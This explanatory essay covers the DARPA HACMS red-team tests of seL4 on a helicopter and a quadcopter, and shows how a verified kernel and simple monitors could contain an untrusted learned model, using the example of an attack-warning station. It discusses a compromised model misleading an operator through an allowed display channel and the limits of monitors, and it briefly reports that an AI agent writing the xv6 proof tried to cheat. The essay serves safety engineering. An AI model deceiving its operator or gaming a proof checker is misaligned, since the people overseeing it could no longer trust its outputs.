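The main field evidence that seL4 can contain hostile software comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. DARPA tested the software first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. At the start of the programme, a "red team" of professional attackers tried to break into both. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers broke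 into the helicopter's original software in less than an hour and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

The Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. The mission computer's software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it:

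1. They moved the whole program, together with Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the program among several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the most important parts, which handled communication, encryption and the mission plan, to run directly on seL4. They used Ivory, a programming language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, where the engineers expected it to have security holes.

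After each phase of the programme, the red team had six weeks to break into the new version (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, and everyone assumed the hardware was correct, but the attackers had all the source code and design documents. In the second phase they also received full control of the Linux virtual machine. They could not break out of it or disrupt the flight of either vehicle. When they attacked the quadcopter from on board while it was flying, they destroyed its vision software, but everything it needed for flight kept working.

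In February 2017, the Little Bird helicopter flew under cyberattack with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software was designed to change its route, and a virus from a USB device was designed to spread through the mission computer, but the pilot never had to touch the controls. DARPA later invited anyone at the hacking convention DEF CON to break into a quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reports that no one succeeded.

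The quadcopter's vision software only looked for objects of a chosen colour, so it was much simpler than a modern learned model. The tests are still relevant, because people with full control of a virtual machine can make it do anything that a model running there could do. They also had the source code and weeks to plan their attacks.

Engineers had proved very little of the helicopter's software correct. The proofs covered the kernel, the code for one type of message between programs and, by the end, two small modules. One of these determined whether the helicopter was on the ground. The other was a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. The rest had weaker guarantees or none:

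- Ivory prevented memory errors in the mission software, but nobody had proved that this software made the right decisions.
- The flight computer ran about 40,000 lines of code on VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.
- Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof.
- The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter was informal.

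Fisher and colleagues list "don't verify all code" among the programme's lessons. The geofence shows why this can work. It is a Simplex monitor protected by a proved kernel, and malware in the camera or loaded by a maintenance worker could not make the Little Bird leave its permitted area.

In its final report, the red team found no breach of isolation in the proved components, but described the vehicles as resilient only against "most forms of attack". A few six-week searches also do not establish a failure rate. Cofer and colleagues designed the tests on the assumption that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the helicopter, so their protection does not extend to an operator who sends a bad command after receiving bad advice.

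### A model that only gives advice

Suppose a learned model helps an operator at an early-warning station decide whether to report an attack. Five programs run on seL4:

- S receives the sensor data;
- M contains the model;
- D controls the operator's display;
- K reads the operator's keyboard;
- C sends the report to the country's leaders.

The security policy allows only these channels:

S → M, S → D, M → D, K → C.

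M can therefore put its assessment on the display, but it has no access to the path that a command takes. Even if an attacker controls everything M does, the proofs guarantee several things, provided the kernel's assumptions hold.

M cannot read or change another program's memory without permission. In particular, it cannot alter the sensor data that S sends to D, so the operator can always compare the model's assessment with the original readings. M also cannot send anything to C, because it has no channel to C, cannot acquire one later, and cannot go through D, which has no channel to C either.

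If the engineers have limited M's share of processor time, M also cannot use up the time that K and C need to send a report. They can limit it by giving M a fixed time slot or by using the kernel's mixed-criticality configuration, which Proofcraft has so far proved correct only on RISC-V.

These guarantees are harder to obtain for a large model, which normally runs on a graphics processor. A graphics processor reads and writes memory directly, and seL4's developers assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave. It would be safer to run the model on a separate computer and connect it to the seL4 machine by a simple cable. A fault in the graphics processor could then corrupt the model's advice, but not C's memory.

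One route from the model to the command remains:

M → D → operator → K → C.

The policy permits every step between programs, and the remaining steps depend on a person, whom no theorem about the kernel covers. Suppose M misclassifies the rising moon as missiles and reports an attack with 97% certainty. The operator believes it and presses the key, and C sends the report. Every theorem still holds, because M used a channel it was allowed to use.

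How often this happens depends on the model and the operator:

P(false report) = P(model gives a false warning) × P(operator accepts it).

If the model gives a false warning in 1 case out of 1,000 and the operator rejects 99 out of 100 of them, a false report goes out once in 100,000 cases. If the operator comes to trust the model after years of good advice and rejects only half of the false warnings, a false report goes out once in 2,000 cases, even though the kernel is just as correct as before.

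Engineers can make it harder for M to deceive the operator by limiting what it can send to D. If M could draw anything on the screen, it could imitate a confirmation from a second sensor. If it can send only "attack", "no attack" or "unclear", with a percentage, and D always labels this as the model's output, the operator knows where it came from. D is small enough for engineers to prove that it always adds this label, but they cannot prove that the output is right.

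### When is a simple rule enough?

A monitor could check the model's output before it reaches anyone. For this to support a strong safety claim, a simple rule must be able to recognise the unsafe outcome in advance. If y is the data available to the monitor and u is the proposed command, the rule has to satisfy

the rule accepts u, given y  ⟹  the backup can still keep the system safe after u.

The data must also be trustworthy without relying on the model, and the backup must be safe to use whenever the rule rejects a command. Some tasks meet these conditions much better than others:

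| Outcome to prevent | What the monitor checks | Data it needs | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft hits the ground | the recovery path stays above the terrain | position, speed, a map | roll level and pull up |
| A helicopter leaves its permitted area | its position stays inside the boundary | position, a map | override the command |
| A car hits a wall | v²/2a ≤ d | speed, distance | brake |
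| A car hits a pedestrian | the car can stop before reaching anyone | the position of every pedestrian | brake |
| A station reports an attack that isn't happening | whether the attack is real | the meaning of the sensor data | none that is always safe |

The first three need only measurements and, in two cases, a map, but the rules are more complicated than they look. Auto GCAS must not act when a system it depends on has failed. If an F-16's navigation system failed, for example, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. A proof that the monitor follows its rule would not show that one of these exceptions was missing.

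If the monitor's rule is right, a model with a monitor and backup can be far safer than the model alone. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two protection systems applies here too, with the model as the complex system and the monitor and backup as the simple one. A sensor that both systems rely on would count as a shared cause of failure.

The rule for pedestrians is as short as the one for walls, but finding pedestrians in a camera image usually takes another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a monitor may have to use AI, provided that it differs from the AI it checks. This may catch some errors, but it gives up most of the benefit of a proof. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they maintain that nobody can assure the accuracy of learned perception. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes an example of a monitor whose sensor uses machine learning.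 It still considers it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guards, which detect when the system might leave its permitted limits, because machine learning could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a cruder rule. A car that brakes for every solid object its radar detects does not have to recognise pedestrians. But it will also brake for objects it could safely have driven over, and it may still hit people the radar fails to detect.

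Other tasks meet the condition because their answers are much easier to check than to find. Untrusted AI agents wrote the xv6 proof, and one tried to cheat, but a proof checker could test every step. At the other extreme, Bloomfield and Rushby describe general office work by language models, where people often recognise a correct answer only when they see it.

Attack warning fails the condition because a monitor would have to decide whether the attack was real, which is the model's own task. Designers could let the model report an attack only when radar and satellites agree, and engineers could prove that a monitor enforces this simple rule. The rule might well have stopped a false alarm caused by the moon. But it only checks whether the two sensors agree, and both can be wrong, or one can fail during a real attack.

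A nuclear warning system also has no safe backup, because blocking a true warning could leave a country's leaders unaware of an attack and passing on a false one could start a war. When Auto GCAS intervenes unnecessarily, by contrast, the pilot usually loses a few seconds. A proved kernel therefore does not overcome Leveson's objection to using AI in nuclear command and control, at least where the AI would judge whether an attack is under way.

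A proved kernel could prevent a learned model from sending a command to a weapon. The kernel's list of capabilities determines whether the model has a channel to the weapon, so we can prove whether it does without defining what an attack looks like.
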